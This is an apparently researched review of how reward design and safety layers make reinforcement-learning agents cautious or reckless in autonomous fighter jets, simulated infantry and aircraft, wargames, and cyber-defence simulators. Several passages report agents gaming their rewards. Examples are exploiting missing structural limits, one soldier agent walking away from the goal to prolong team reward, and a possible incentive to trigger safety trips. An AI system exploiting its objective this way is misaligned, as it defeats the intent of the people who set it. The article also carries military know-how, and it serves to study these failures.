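The first flights took place in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 that month. ACE agents flew some of them, dogfighting computer-generated opponents, and the laboratory's own agents flew others against a simulated opponent beyond visual range. By September 2023 the X-62A had completed 21 test flights for ACE. It then flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

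Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed ACE for DARPA, confirmed that its method was deep reinforcement learning. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the developers, describes agents that fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

### A limit missing from the simulations

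In simulation, ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots. But Hefron told reporters in April 2024 that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The team added such rules before live flying began.

An agent would exploit the gap because, at any given speed, a higher load on the wings turns the aircraft faster. Pilots measure this load in multiples of gravity, or g, and an F-16 is built for about 9 g. In a level turn at speed v and load n, the aircraft turns at a rate of g√(n² − 1)/v. The figures below are for 200 m/s.

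| Load | Turn rate | Time to turn 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 6 g | 17 degrees per second | 10.8 seconds |
| 9 g | 25 degrees per second | 7.2 seconds |
| 12 g | 34 degrees per second | 5.4 seconds |

An agent that could pull 12 g without losing points would finish a turn almost two seconds sooner than one that kept to 9 g, a long time in a gunfight. The officials gave no figures, so it's unclear whether any of the simulated wins depended on turns that a real airframe could not withstand.

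The team caught this documented omission from the training objective in time, and the X-62A's own safety system would probably have limited the damage if they hadn't. Public accounts do not specify whether the team wrote the new rules as a penalty, a hard cap on the controls or both. The choice affects how cautious the agent becomes, because a penalty that starts below the limit also discourages turns the aircraft could safely make, while a cap removes only the turns beyond the limit.

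A much smaller aircraft shows what such a penalty can look like. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a drone that went on to intercept manoeuvring fixed-wing targets in real flight. Its main danger was stalling, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The penalty is zero up to a warning angle and then rises to its full size at the limit, by the formula

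(e^(−3x) − 1)/(e^(−3) − 1)

where x is the fraction of the way from the warning angle to the limit. A quarter of the way up, the drone already pays 56% of the full penalty, and halfway up it pays 82%. The full penalty outweighs the most the drone can earn by closing on its target. It therefore has good reason to turn back well short of a stall, at the price of some of the hardest turns its wing could manage.

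ACE's pilots found another fault only on early test flights, when they noticed that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers built this into training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no numbers. If the shots did become more accurate, the added caution made the agent safer without a trade-off in accuracy, and the earlier aggression had been hurting its aim.

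The interceptor drone's reward also discourages rushing. At each step, the drone earns points in proportion to tanh(closing speed/safe speed), which levels off as closing speed rises. It earns 76% of the maximum at the safe speed and 96% at twice that speed, so it gains little by going faster.

### Layers of protection, and what they do to caution

In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says that no civil or military route exists for certifying machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The ACE team instead added safeguards around the agents. Most guard against danger, and some make over-caution harder to see.

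The outermost layer was the training rules that human pilots follow in practice fights. According to Shield AI, these included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, and breaking either limit was grounds for stopping the fight. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that had organised the AlphaDogfight Trials, implemented and monitored the rules and built the software linking the agents to the aircraft. According to The Debrief, Valpiani said the agents committed no violations during the campaign. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, by contrast, agents had routinely flown within 500 feet of their opponents.

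Those rules make attacks less effective. Under the damage formula from the trials, an aircraft attacking head-on at a steady speed does 36% of its damage between 1,000 and 500 feet, which a 1,000-foot separation limit rules out. The actual loss is larger because the aircraft has to start turning away before it reaches the limit. The closest approaches in the 2023 dogfights were 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which the two jets were converging, the agent was a little over half a second from the limit. An agent that breaks off early may simply be following the rules, so a fair test for over-caution would compare it with the boldest flying the rules allow.

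Before an agent could fly live, Shield AI also required it to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. An agent that ran away from every fight might meet the defensive target, but it would fail the offensive one.

Automatic "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s backed up the training rules. They monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the recovery can be disconcerting because things still seem to be going wrong at first. He rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard study for flight-testing neural-network controllers on full-size aircraft,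 combines similar protections: a monitor for the aircraft's limits, collision avoidance and a geofence, or virtual boundary.

A safety trip ends the whole run, while the spacecraft filters replace only a single command. It also fires before the aircraft reaches the limit, so the agent can't use the last part of the aircraft's performance. But the trips let the testers take more risks. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory credited them with allowing his team to fly an agent, revise it and fly it again within hours. Whether the agents learned to keep away from the limits depends on how training scored a trip, which is not public. If a trip ended a simulated fight without a penalty, a losing agent would have had an incentive to trigger one, like the rover that drives off a ledge to stop losing points.

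Safety pilots could also disconnect the agent. Hefron said they never had to take control in the preparatory flights, and Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they did not use the disconnect switch in the dogfights either. This is good evidence that the agents did nothing alarming enough for a pilot to step in. It doesn't rule out automatic trips, and it is almost no evidence about whether the agents were too passive, since a safety pilot has no reason to take over from an agent that turns away from a good shot.

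The team also made the fights progressively harder during the flight tests. The X-62A flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. An agent under attack mostly has to get away, so it is less likely to rush at the other aircraft. For the same reason, an over-cautious agent could do well in the defensive fights and show its excessive caution only once it had to attack. Nobody has said whether training followed the same order.

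Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win/loss ratio on national security grounds. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the team tested. That is reasonable for a programme about safety and trust, but a ratio that included draws would be one of the few public signs of whether the agents pressed their attacks. There is also no public count of safety trips, runs that ended early or runs in which an agent was too cautious. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but it is unclear from the quote whether he meant simulated or real ones, so the figure can't replace the missing results.

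### Training for an aircraft the simulator gets wrong

Even a simulator with all the right rules differs from the aircraft, which engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. After the December 2022 flights, Hefron said the team had met no major issues but had seen some differences from the simulated results. He considered these differences normal (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

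The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next so that the agent has to cope with many slightly different aircraft. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of racing drones, varied thrust, drag and resistance to rotation by up to 10% either way and mass by up to 5%. It also added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds before the drone carried out a command.

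Wide randomisation can make a policy cautious even if the reward stays the same. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *One Net to Rule Them All*, using small drones that flew through gates on a figure-eight course. The reward always gave points for progress towards the next gate, with a small penalty for fast rotation and a penalty of 10 for a collision. Only the amount of randomisation changed. The table shows the results for their smaller drone, which are averages over three 12-second flights except for the range of gates passed.

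| Randomisation | Score in simulation | Score in real flight | Average speed in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 6.5 m/s | 5–7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 7.1 m/s | 38–39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 6.5 m/s | 35–36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 6.4 m/s | 37 |

The policy trained without randomisation had the best score in simulation but failed almost immediately in real flight. It had learned to fly at the limit of the simulated drone, which differed slightly from the real one. With 30% randomisation, the simulated and real scores nearly matched, but the drone was slower because a policy that must also work with much weaker motors has to leave a margin. Among these settings, 10% was clearly the best, and the team could only find that out by flying the real drone. No fighter programme has published a comparison like this.

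### Have Remy

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, its advanced development division, tried domain randomisation on the X-62A. Their project, Have Remy, trained agents to dodge missiles. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and tested them in simplified, randomised scenarios, Aerospace America reports. The best moved on to more realistic simulators. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the team hoped the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range of variations the agents had encountered in training.

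At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in the autumn. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft in response to a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded the safety limits. The crew then took back the controls. The flights covered more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

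Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the crew expected, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Sometimes they did something no pilot would recognise as missile evasion. In one run, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, whereas a pilot would bank left and pull back. This put the crew on the outside of the turn and produced negative g, so they floated up against their straps while the aircraft continued into a dive. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

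The manoeuvre was within what the test allowed, and the simulated missile may well have been harder to evade by ordinary means. The most likely explanation is that the training score gave little or no weight to the comfort of the people on board, although Lockheed Martin has not published the score. The manoeuvre would be harmless on a drone, but human bodies tolerate much less negative g than positive, so a crewed aircraft needs a limit on negative g even where the airframe does not.

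According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g, the maximum for these tests, and stayed above a minimum speed without the pilots needing to intervene. In the level turn calculated earlier, an aircraft at 6 g turns at about two-thirds of its rate at 9 g. Some simulated missiles that hit the X-62A might therefore have missed a jet flying to the F-16's full limit.

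This is one reason why the number of missiles evaded would be a poor measure of the agents. Another, according to the team, is that some scenarios were impossible to survive, so a hit did not mean that the agent had made a mistake. The team judged success by whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation. Lockheed Martin developed monitoring programs to check this during the flights, and Wang, Wu and a Lockheed Martin manager all said that the transfer from simulation had worked.

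Transfer is a sensible goal for a project about training methods, but achieving it does not show whether an agent is suitably cautious. An agent that dodges far too early in the simulator and does the same in the air has transferred perfectly. The task also gave over-caution little room to appear, because each run began with a missile on its way. The agent never had to judge whether a warning was false or whether evading was worth abandoning a mission. The participants have not published how many runs ended in an escape, a hit or a breach of the safety limits.

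The public accounts also don't mention reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin describes agents that learn from billions of randomised simulated missions, so they almost certainly used it or something close to it.

### Real sensors in 2026

The agents in the ACE dogfights did not have to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors, uncooperative adversaries and contested environments among the things missing from the X-62A's tests. A sensor can lose its target or report one that isn't there. An agent trained on perfect information may confidently chase a false target, while one trained on very noisy information may hold back from a real one.

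In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tried the X-62A with an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. An AI agent used the sensor's live data to steer the jet towards a crewed T-38 trainer and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Human operators had locked on to the targets in earlier tests, but this time the AI did so itself, a spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and the count of 27 excludes any runs in which the agent lost the target or declined to close in. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force mentions reinforcement learning.

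A parallel programme that month tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler mentions the test in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but does not report how often the rules intervened.

There is only one X-62A, but under the VENOM programme the Air Force and DARPA have been converting ordinary F-16s so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. Pilots flew the converted jets in June 2026 to check that they were airworthy, and an AI agent took control of one in flight in July, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent.

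VENOM's engineers planned for the problem that had not shown up in ACE's simulations. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that, before flight, they set out to confirm in a ground simulator that an agent's commands "cannot break the aircraft or pilot". The aircraft's limits should hold whatever the agent commands, which protects the jet even if the training objective has another flaw. But the agent still needs to train with the same limits in place, because otherwise it will plan turns that the aircraft's limits prevent and end up somewhere it did not plan to be.

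The VENOM jets will serve a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). The name does not show that the programme uses reinforcement learning. DARPA's *AIR* page mentions only a mix of existing and emerging algorithms combined with feedback from human experts, and DARPA declined to identify the contractors that built the agents.

AIR's goal is combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, told Aerospace America that the tests would begin with dogfights and move to one-on-one fights at growing distances. Fights of two against two and four against four would follow. He said the agents would have to work with the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots, whereas those on the X-62A had "perfect" information. (That was true of the ACE dogfights, but the infrared intercepts in April had already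 used a live sensor.)

At such distances, an agent may have to decide whether to attack a contact it cannot identify with certainty, which may be a decoy. Waiting for better information can give the enemy the first shot, and firing early can waste a missile or hit the wrong aircraft. DARPA (2026) quotes Valpiani, who says "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in such conditions.

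## Simulated combat units that hide, flee or attack

Whether a simulated soldier or aircraft hides, flees or attacks depends partly on how much reward it loses if the enemy destroys it. A designer can subtract points when a unit dies, or let a dead unit miss the rewards it would have earned later. The units' behaviour matters to armed forces because they use simulated enemies to train people and test plans.

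### Soldiers who would not leave cover

In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to React to an Ambush for Military Simulations*, Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2024) set out to make better opponents for training exercises. Most current simulations have simple enemies that don't adapt, so human instructors have to play the enemy in any complicated scenario.

In one task, three agents had to walk to a goal while staying out of sight of an enemy that stood still and, at first, could not shoot. They gained reward for getting closer to the goal and lost reward for being visible. Aris and colleagues write that a penalty linked to exploration usually produces "catatonic" agents. An agent has to move to find the goal, but moving exposes it, so it learns to stop moving.

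The researchers replaced the penalty with a reward for staying hidden, but they also had to balance this delicately against the reward for approaching the goal. They do not publish the reward weights, so the figures below are invented. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 and takes 20 steps in full view. An episode lasts up to 100 steps but ends when the agent arrives.

| Points per step | Penalty for being visible: hide | Penalty for being visible: cross | Reward for being hidden: hide | Reward for being hidden: cross |
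|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 100 | 10 |

An agent that earns 0.2 points for each step it stays hidden should stay where it is, because reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the reward. An agent that instead loses 0.2 points for each step it is visible should cross to the goal. With a much smaller weight, both agents move but have little reason to use cover.

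Learning became more stable when the researchers let the enemy shoot, which exposed the agents to the danger that visibility had stood in for. A dead agent could not collect the goal reward, and this was enough to teach the agents to avoid fire. In the invented example, an agent that survives the crossing with probability p earns 10p points on average for crossing and 0 for hiding. It therefore crosses, preferably by the route with the highest p, and the designers have no visibility weight to tune.

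However, under this reward, survival has value only as a means of reaching the goal. An agent with a 5% chance of getting across still has an expected reward of 0.5 points, so it tries to cross, although few soldiers would. By the break-even rule from the first section, a penalty of 10 for dying would stop it from trying whenever its chance was below 50%. Aris and colleagues report no success rates for either version, so their finding about enemy fire is qualitative.

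At one point, one of the three agents began to walk away from the goal, which raised the team's score even though it looked like desertion. The agents earned reward for standing on the goal, which was meant to stop them wandering off before their teammates arrived. The episode ended once all three were close, so two agents could keep collecting this reward as long as the third stayed away. The researchers adjusted the final reward so that finishing the episode always scored higher than prolonging it.

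The researchers also trained agents with a switch in their observations. When the switch was on, the agents charged through enemy fire to reach a goal, and one or two of them usually died. When it was off, they ran the other way to survive as long as possible. A single policy learned both behaviours, so a human or another program could choose how much risk the agents took without retraining them. The researchers hope to have a commander agent set such goals for its subordinates.

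In the last task, an enemy appeared halfway to the goal, and the agents had to stop walking to shoot accurately. They learned to stop, kill the enemy and walk on, though they occasionally looped back towards the start first.

### A reward for escaping that shortened lives

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) built a commander of this kind for simulated aircraft. It repeatedly chooses whether each aircraft uses its fight policy or its escape policy. The aircraft fly at a constant altitude and have perfect information about those around them.

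The fight policy earns between 1 and 2 for destroying an opponent. It loses 2 if an opponent destroys it, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the map. By the break-even rule, it should attack only when its chance of winning exceeds 50% to 67%, depending on the size of the reward. The escape policy can also shoot, but it has the same penalties and no rewards.

The team tested two versions of a reward for getting away, intended to teach escape. The first added 0.1 per step when opponents were more than 13 km away and subtracted 0.1 when they were within 6 km. The second gave the bonus only above 600 knots and the penalty only below 300 knots.

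In training fights of up to 300 steps, the agents with penalties alone survived longest, although Selmonaj and colleagues describe the other two as only slightly worse. In later tests, agents trained with the added terms were defeated more often, especially those with the speed condition, which flew faster and left the map more often.

The researchers attribute this to the way the bonuses add up. Twenty steps at a safe distance earn 2 points, which cancels the penalty for being destroyed, and 50 steps cancel the penalty for leaving the map. An agent can therefore be destroyed and still finish with a positive total, which they say weakens the penalties.

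That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent at a safe distance that gets killed loses 2 points and all the bonuses it would have earned afterwards, so the bonus should make it more careful. Another possible explanation is the penalty for being close. With the team's discount factor of 0.95, an endless series of 0.1-point losses adds up to a loss of 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 points, the same as the penalty for dying. The table shows the discounted total for an agent whose pursuer stays within 6 km until it shoots the agent down.

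| Steps survived | Penalties only | With the distance terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 20 | −0.72 | −2.00 |
| 60 | −0.09 | −2.00 |

With penalties alone, every extra step of survival improves the score. With the distance terms, surviving longer makes no difference unless the agent has some chance of getting more than 6 km away. This resembles the case of the rover that drives off a ledge to stop losing points, except that here the agent gains nothing by being destroyed sooner.

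The bonus also drew aircraft towards the edge of the training map, which was 30 km on each side. With an opponent in the middle, an aircraft flying straight towards the nearest edge would start to earn the bonus only 2 km before reaching it. The slower of the two aircraft types had a top speed of 600 knots and could never earn the speed bonus. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but their result shows that rewarding the appearance of safety, such as distance or speed, can work worse than a plain penalty for dying.

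The penalty-only agents all survived against the best fight policy in more than half of the encounters with up to three aircraft on each side.

### Caution that turned wins into draws

In the same study, one penalty made aircraft more cautious than the team wanted. In one version of the fight policy, an aircraft hit by a teammate lost 2 points, in addition to the 2 points that the shooter lost. Friendly fire became less common, but draws rose notably. The team kept the original reward, concluding that accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat results. That choice is defensible when the goal is to win simulated fights, but an air force would probably give much more weight to its own pilots' safety.

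The commander's results show a similar pattern. Selmonaj and colleagues tested 16 versions of it in three-against-three fights, each over 1,000 episodes. The table gives average results for the four versions that ordered aircraft to fight most often and for the four that ordered them to escape most often.

| Commanders | Share of orders to fight | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that fought most | 87–94% | 57.5% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
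| Four that fled most | 68–72% | 48.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% |

The commanders that fled more often lost as many fights as the bolder ones, but won fewer and drew more. Lockheed Martin's agent 10 had a similar record in the AlphaDogfight tests. All four of the bolder commanders could choose which opponent to attack, while the other four could only send an aircraft against the nearest one, so better targeting may explain the extra wins.

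### Zero-sum rewards and fights without a hit

Designers can also make survival more or less attractive by changing how one side's gain affects the other side's score. Under a zero-sum reward, one aircraft's gain is the other's loss, so the two scores always add up to zero. Under a non-zero-sum reward, both can gain or both can lose. Here is an invented example for aircraft A and B.

| Outcome | Zero-sum: A, B | Non-zero-sum: A, B |
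|---|---|---|
| A shoots down B | +10, −10 | +10, −10 |
| Both crash | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Both keep their distance | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

A zero-sum reward can't penalise both aircraft for avoiding a fight, because a loss for one is a gain for the other. If aircraft A has an even chance of winning, attacking is worth 0 on average, the same as keeping away. With the non-zero-sum reward, A loses 2 points for keeping away, so it should attack whenever its chance of winning exceeds 40%. In theory, a zero-sum reward should still produce fights between unequal aircraft, because the stronger one gains by attacking, but that aircraft has to learn to catch an opponent that is trying to get away.

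Greco's *ACE* compared the two kinds of reward in a realistic simulation of two F-16s. (ACE stands for Autonomous Combat Environment and is unrelated to DARPA's ACE programme.) In the zero-sum version, each aircraft earned up to 1 point per step for being in a better position than its opponent. Flying below 1,000 m or above 10,000 m counted as a crash, and the aircraft that crashed lost 5,000 points while the other gained 5,000. An aircraft could therefore gain as much by staying in the air until its opponent crashed as by holding a perfect position for 5,000 steps.

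The non-zero-sum version took 5,000 points from an aircraft that crashed but gave nothing to the survivor. Each aircraft also lost 0.08 points per step, and up to 0.6 per step when the two were more than 5 km apart, so both lost points in a stand-off. An aircraft earned 30 points for a hit and another 250 for destroying its opponent, which lost the same number of points. Below 2,000 m, the rewards for fighting shrank gradually, to 5% of their normal size at the crash limit. This made the aircraft less likely to chase an opponent into the ground without making it over-cautious higher up.

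Greco reports the average number of hits each aircraft scored over ten test fights, but not how many of the fights ended in a win, a loss or a stalemate.

| Reward | What each aircraft could observe | Hits by first aircraft | Hits by second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Itself and its opponent | 0 | 0 |
| Non-zero-sum | Itself and its opponent | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Non-zero-sum, longer training | Itself and its opponent | 15.0 | 1.7 |
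| Zero-sum | Itself only | 0 | 0 |
| Non-zero-sum | Itself only | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Under the zero-sum reward, neither aircraft hit the other, so the fights must have ended in a stalemate or with an aircraft outside the altitude limits. Greco suggests that the agents either could not reach and hold a firing position or had learned to avoid a decisive loss instead of finishing the fight.

In the thesis, a stand-off carried a penalty under one reward but not the other, and only the agents penalised for it learned to score hits. This doesn't show that zero-sum rewards make aircraft passive in general, because the two versions also defined the firing zone differently. It reached 900 m and 15 degrees from the nose in the zero-sum version, and 1,500 m and 30 degrees in the other, so the second zone was about 18 times as large by volume. An agent exploring at random would come across a firing position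 far more often with the larger zone. Greco also trained with a single random seed, so another run might have turned out differently. Heron Systems' agent attacked boldly even though it weighed gains and losses equally.

### A unit that waited on rough ground

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have trained agents in Atlatl, a turn-based wargame the school developed for AI research. Units such as infantry and artillery move across a board of hexagons, and the simulator removes any unit whose strength falls below half. *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) describes several agents that avoided combat, some for good reasons and others without good reason.

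In Atlatl, the blue side gains 1 point for each point of damage it does and loses 2 for each point it takes. The agents learned from a modified version of this score. They received a reward only in turns when the score was positive, and it was multiplied by the share of their units still alive. Losing one of two units therefore brought no negative reward, but it halved the agent's later rewards. As in the infantry study, agents that died lost their future rewards.

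In one simulation, trained agents attacked or avoided an enemy depending on the value of a city. Two blue units faced one red unit, and a city elsewhere on the map gave a bonus every turn to whoever held it. When the city was worth nothing, all five trained agents had the blue units attack the red unit together. At 60 points a turn, all five went round the red unit and straight to the city. At 20 points, the best plan was to destroy the red unit first and then take the city, which scored about 240 points in training. Three agents learned this plan, while the other two ignored the enemy and scored 180. Those two were too cautious by the standard of their own reward, because they stopped exploring before they discovered that fighting first would score more.

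Cannon and Goericke then tried to train both sides. They expected a single red unit to occupy rough ground, where infantry takes half the usual damage, and to destroy the two blue units as they attacked. Two of the three red agents moved to rough ground but never attacked in the test games. The scoring did not discourage attacks, since the red side gained 2 points for each point of damage it did and lost only 1 for each point it took.

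The blue agent often headed for the city instead of attacking, but the red units stayed where they were. Waiting there would have been sensible against an enemy that attacked. The third red agent went to the city. It was outnumbered and blue had the better ground, but red usually won because the blue agent typically did not shoot back.

The thesis attributes such failures largely to unfamiliar situations. The blue agent had trained against a red unit that moved at random, so it had not learned what to do against one that acted with a purpose. Selmonaj and colleagues saw a similar failure in their aircraft, which sometimes fled under the fight policy even when they heavily outnumbered their opponents. They suspect that the aircraft had too little training in such lopsided fights. If they are right, a higher reward for attacking would not have fixed the problem.

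In the thesis, one blue agent found a red unit blocking the only way to the city. It used its first unit to do as much damage as possible, lost it, then destroyed the red unit with its second and took the city. This is the closest any agent comes to suicidal behaviour, though the thesis does not describe it that way. When the agent could attack from rough ground instead, it pulled its damaged unit back and sent in the fresh one, so the sacrifice looks more like a way to take the city than indifference to losses.

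### Testing a plan against the wrong enemy

A simulated enemy that is too passive can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose planners are testing a supply route on which an ambush would destroy eight of 20 trucks. If the simulated enemy attacks in one run out of ten, the average loss in the simulation is 0.8 trucks. If the real enemy would attack half the time, the expected loss is four trucks.

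A reckless simulated enemy can make a route look safer or more dangerous than it is. If it leaves good cover to charge at the convoy's guards, it may die before it does much harm, and the route will look safer than it would be against an enemy that waited. If it attacks at any odds and gets through, it may cause losses that a real commander would never have sacrificed their own forces to inflict, and the planners may give up a sound route.

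Selmonaj and colleagues developed their system to find effective courses of action for defence scenarios, and its results in tests depended on how willing the enemy was to fight. In fights of three against three, their best commander won 63.7% of the time and lost 16.2% against opponents that fought about three-quarters of the time and fled the rest. It won only about half its fights, and lost more often, when opponents always fought. When they always fled, it hardly ever lost but had more draws. Planners who tested only against opponents that always fled would conclude that the tactics carried almost no risk.

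Training against a stationary enemy can also leave an agent unprepared for one that moves. Cannon and Goericke's first blue agent learned to beat a red unit that shot back but never moved. When it later faced a red unit that could move and was itself learning, it took random actions throughout. Human trainees would adapt better, but they too could come to rely on the enemy staying still.

None of these studies compared its agents with records of how real troops or pilots behave. The designers chose rewards to make training work, so an agent's willingness to die reflects those choices and is weak evidence of how a real enemy would behave. Planners could allow for this by testing the same plan against several simulated opponents that give survival different weights. Aris and colleagues gave their infantry a switch that turned a charge into a retreat without retraining, and a similar switch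 might be an easy way to vary the opponents.

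## Learned defenders of computer networks

A program that defends a computer network also faces an opponent, but it has to act while other people are using the network. The agent looks for signs of an intruder and can scan the network, restore a machine from a clean copy, isolate it or wait. Doing too little lets the attacker spread until it reaches something valuable, while doing too much interrupts the work that the network exists to support. A policy of shutting down a machine at every alert is reckless, though it may look cautious, because it does harm that the designers would not have accepted.

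Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Many organisations already use fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. The evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

### What each response costs

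Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trace an intrusion through a test network of eight machines. The attacker breaks into a public web server, setting off a single alert that looks like many harmless ones that morning. The attacker then guesses a weak password on a second server and copies a database. Meanwhile, an administrator's routine health check looks exactly like an attacker's scan. Isolating the web server early would stop the attack but cut off the server's users. Rebooting a machine can remove the intruder's foothold but also ends users' sessions. Waiting leaves the database exposed.

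A designer has to assign a reward or penalty to each of these outcomes. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the reward function that comes with Yawning Titan, a simulator developed for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The agent gains 0.5 for doing nothing and loses 1 for restoring a machine or 10 for isolating one. It also loses 1 for each compromised machine, but only when the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Leaving aside some smaller terms, an agent defending 50 machines could earn 0.5 per step by waiting while the attacker took the first 15. An agent with a short planning horizon might wait in this way, although one that looked far enough ahead would act sooner.

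Other designers instead try to make a defender more active. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes rewards that subtract 5 points for doing nothing and then 1 more repeatedly. According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), hidden penalties can lead a basic agent either to hesitate while an attacker spreads or to disrupt critical services.

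### Five rewards in two simulators

Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London tested whether simpler rewards would produce better defenders. Dstl and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funded the study.

In one version of Yawning Titan, the network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks in 90% of time steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy.

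The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of the one used in CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition. Its 13 machines include user computers, company servers and a key server that supports a factory. The attacker starts on one user computer, from which the defender can't remove it, and takes the shortest route to the key server. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared MiniCAGE with the original using six pairings of simple attackers and defenders, and the scores matched almost perfectly.

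The study compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user computers |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the key server |
| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | both of the above |
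| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | not tested |
| Usual dense | −1 per compromised machine, −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | the competition's own reward |

For each setting, the researchers trained 25 agents separately and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

### Compromises that ordinary scoring misses

Researchers usually judge a network defender by its average reward, but they can't use it to compare agents trained on different rewards. Average reward can also miss attacks, because the attacker and defender take turns within each time step and the simulator calculates the reward only at the end. If the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender then restores one, the step ends with two compromised machines and the reward doesn't reflect the new compromise.

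Bates and colleagues instead use a "ground truth" score, which first appeared in *Less is more?* (2025), a forerunner of their study. The score is the number of compromised machines during the step or at its end, whichever is higher. In the example, the score is 3.

The difference is large when the attacker moves first in Yawning Titan. The defender's best strategy is to restore the first machine after every attack, but the attacker still holds a machine for part of 90% of the steps, so the ground truth score is 0.9. The sparse positive agents achieved this score, and their ordinary reward was 100 out of 100, the same as if nobody had attacked.

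### Results in the simpler simulator

The table gives the average number of compromised machines in Yawning Titan, across all network sizes and orders of play. The last column gives the CVaR at 5%.

| Reward | Average | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Usual dense | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 |

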